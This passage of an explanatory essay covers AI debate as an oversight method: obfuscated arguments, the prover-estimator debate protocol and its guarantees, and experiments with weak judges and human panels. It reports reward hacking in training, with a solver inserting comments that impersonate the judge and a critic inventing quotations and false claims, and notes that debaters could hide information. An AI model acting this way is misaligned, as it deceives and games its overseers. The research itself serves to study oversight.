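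B has to pick an interval, which A then splits into ten again. A needs to cover only the numbers up to the square root of the product, but it still takes about 308 rounds to reach a single number that the judge can try as a divisor. If B guesses each time, its chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. B can't win just by insisting that there is an error somewhere, because it could say the same about a long argument for a true claim. The judge could run Miller–Rabin here too, but the example represents disputes in which the judge can't follow the debaters' reasons for suspecting an error.

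The example also assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the findings don't break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that uses 617-digit products like the one above. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number in September, but this took coordinated computing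 power and no new algorithm. As far as the public knows, ordinary computers still can't factor a 617-digit number of this kind. A fast method would invalidate the example but wouldn't solve the problem, because debaters can face other errors that are easier to detect than to locate.

The doubly-efficient debate described earlier avoids obfuscation by making A write out every step in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. Recursive debate avoids writing out the whole argument, so a recursive method that obfuscation can't defeat would be useful.

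### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which one system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the error and instead says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover is rewarded only for showing that these probabilities are wrong. In the July 2026 version, a debate with A as prover and B as estimator goes as follows.

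1. A answers a yes-or-no question, say "yes, the seal will withstand the heat". B gives the probability that the true answer is yes, say 40%. A random draw then comes out yes with that probability, and A receives a small opening payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. A says whether B's 40% is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims, with a fixed rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
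3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A second random draw picks a set of answers using B's probabilities, and the rule turns them into a yes or a no. If A said "too low", it receives 60% of that round's stake from B after a yes, and pays B 40% of the stake after a no.
5. A picks one subclaim to pursue. B's probability for it takes the place of the 40%, and the process repeats from step 2 with a larger stake.
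6. At the lowest level, the judge's answer replaces the random draw. A copy of A that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this last claim, so A can't tailor it to the argument.

Suppose B's probabilities for the subclaims imply a 90% chance that the seal will withstand the heat. This contradicts B's earlier 40%, and A gains on average 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5 times the stake. B can avoid this by choosing probabilities for the subclaims that also imply 40%. But if the claim is true and A has supported it with true subclaims, B must then give at least one of them too low a probability. A picks that subclaim, and B faces the same choice at a higher stake. If B never corrects itself, the judge's answer exposes the error.

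Under these rules, A has much less to gain by hiding an error. Suppose A makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, B would pick the false one only a tenth of the time. Here, B opens with 0% for the claim, gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, and says that exactly one is false. Every draw then makes the main claim false, as B said, so A earns nothing in that round.

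A can still pick a subclaim and say that B's 90% is too low. If the judge ruled on it immediately, with a stake of 1, A would gain 0.1 if the subclaim was true and lose 0.9 if it was false. A's average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To come out ahead on average, A would have to know more than B about where the error is. If A could find a subclaim that was 95% likely to be true, it would gain 0.05 on average. If A instead splits its chosen subclaim into ten to hide the error again, B gives each part a 1% chance of being false.

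### Arguments that survive small errors

An estimator can also defeat some honest arguments by slightly doubting many subclaims. A proof with ten essential steps fails if any one is wrong, so the estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each step a 90% chance of being correct. The protocol therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only when an argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion.

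An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies favour the drug. Errors in ten of those 40 would remove the majority. In the worst case, exactly ten of the 40, picked at random, are wrong. Each favourable study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion has a 100% chance, which is four times as high, so *ρ* is 4. If each study had only a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most an 8% chance. For the proof with ten essential steps, *ρ* is 10.

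Stability is also why the stakes have to grow. If *ρ* is 4 and B's probability for a true claim is 40 points too low, B can avoid contradicting itself with errors of only 10 points in the subclaims. The protocol makes each stake *ρ* times the previous one, so B loses just as much from the smaller error. With three levels of subclaims, the opening payment is 1/256, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and then 1 when the judge answers. If B opens with 0% for a true claim, it deprives A of the 1/256 but loses at least 1/64 on average in the later rounds.

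The original 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. That definition limited changes in the subclaims' conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits changes in each subclaim's probability taken alone. In the drug example, each favourable study taken alone has a 25% chance of being wrong, but if the first 30 are right, the other ten are certain to be wrong. A limit on conditional probabilities would exclude this case, although an estimator is allowed to describe it. Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the paper, found and corrected the mistake.

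### What the theorem guarantees, and at what cost

Completeness is the guarantee for an honest prover. If A can answer every subclaim and its argument is *ρ*-stable, A earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average against any estimator, however powerful, where *d* is the number of levels. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, the minimum is 1/4⁴, or 1/256.

Soundness means that for every strategy A might use, including dishonest ones, some estimator limits A's average payoff to its share of correct answers times 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), plus a small margin *η*. If A answers 90% of the questions correctly, its average payoff is therefore at most 0.9/256 plus the margin. This limit holds even if A's arguments are unstable and obfuscated. The developer can also use the payoff to check whether training has worked, since a low average means that A is giving wrong answers or relying on arguments it can't support.

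The drawback of this safety is that the protocol may reject a true claim. If A knows only an unstable argument for the claim, A loses, because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of that kind from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use the protocol for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

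The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor on the order of

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / *η*²

for *q* subclaims at each split and a question of *n* bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small constant and call the two systems' effort comparable. But with ten subclaims, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. The margin also has to be much smaller than 1/256 to be useful, and if it is a hundredth of that, 1/*η*² is about 650 million. These are upper limits, so a real estimator might need far less, but they offer no assurance that the method is affordable.

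The proof also doesn't show how to build the estimator. It starts with an estimator that treats all answers as equally likely, and corrects it whenever A could tell its probabilities from the truth. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, so a fairly small estimator must exist. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, so a developer would have to train the estimator and hope that it comes close. Because the theorem lets the estimator respond to the prover's strategy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training it several times for each change to the prover.

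### From yes-or-no claims to 2% against 8%

The theorem covers questions that already have a yes-or-no answer and a checkable proof of moderate length, whichever answer is correct. Whether the pump will fail has no answer yet. B's percentages inside the debate measure its uncertainty about an existing answer, so they aren't estimates of the pump's risk of failing. The manager could instead ask whether the chance of failure is above 5%, which is all they need to know to decide about the standby.

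Someone must then define the right answer. For the simulator, it is the share of failing inputs, but nobody knows how to give short proofs of an exact count. For the real pump, it could be the number that a specified review of the evidence would reach, with engineers judging the smallest points. The waterworks would have to write down that review and show that its conclusion is stable. Stability would be easier to show for a conclusion of 8% than for one of 5.1%, which a slight error could move across the threshold.

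The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions. With three levels, honesty is worth only 1/256 on average, while the payoff from a single debate can be anywhere between about −1.33 and 1.33, so a single payoff is weak evidence of who was right. The small reward for honesty must also outweigh anything the prover gains by lying. To match a $5 commission, the manager would have to set the final stake at $1,280.

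A and B have probably not been trained to play such a game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments. They also leave two other problems for future work: systematic errors in the judge's answers, and the possibility that a debater could hide information in its choice of subclaims.

### Training against a weaker judge

Debates without recursion are simpler and have been easier to test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and received no further training. Its verdicts determined the reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The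 judge voted eight times on each problem, and the solver and critic divided the reward according to the votes.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy was modest, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. A developer without the correct answers couldn't have known when to stop training.

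Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. One critique protected this judge less well, but adding the solver's rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with one critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. A manager who understands little about seals should therefore let A answer B's objections.

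The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward depended on the solver losing. Kenton and colleagues think that, without word limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

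Several variations did no better than having no critic, or did worse. These included allowing draws, using a critic that didn't learn, and showing the judge two solutions to compare. The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This critic improved only slowly, although a critic trained only to classify the solutions could learn to do so accurately. A system may therefore be able to identify the right answer and still fail to convince a weak judge.

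### People and models as judges

Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In several studies where debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, debate improved the judge's accuracy. Without such an advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The waterworks example is closer to the studies with hidden texts, since the systems may have read inspection reports and test data that the manager hasn't.

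In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and several language models on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers selected the people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. They did not give the models in the table such a belief.

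| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Accuracy did not improve among people who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the two statements, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports using two opposing systems. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

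The table doesn't show that people learn more from debate than models do, because the models had less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. The accuracy of three other commercial models hardly changed. Newer models have replaced most of these judges, but because results varied between them, the manager should test any model on questions with known answers before using it as a judge.

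People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Of all the participants who judged the statement under debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were correct, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. When several people's judgements were combined, with more weight given to the more confident, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

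Discussion could make a panel less accurate when its judges were copies of one model. In panels of three, a judge alone in holding the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. If the manager's only available judges are copies of one model, they should vote without seeing one another's answers.
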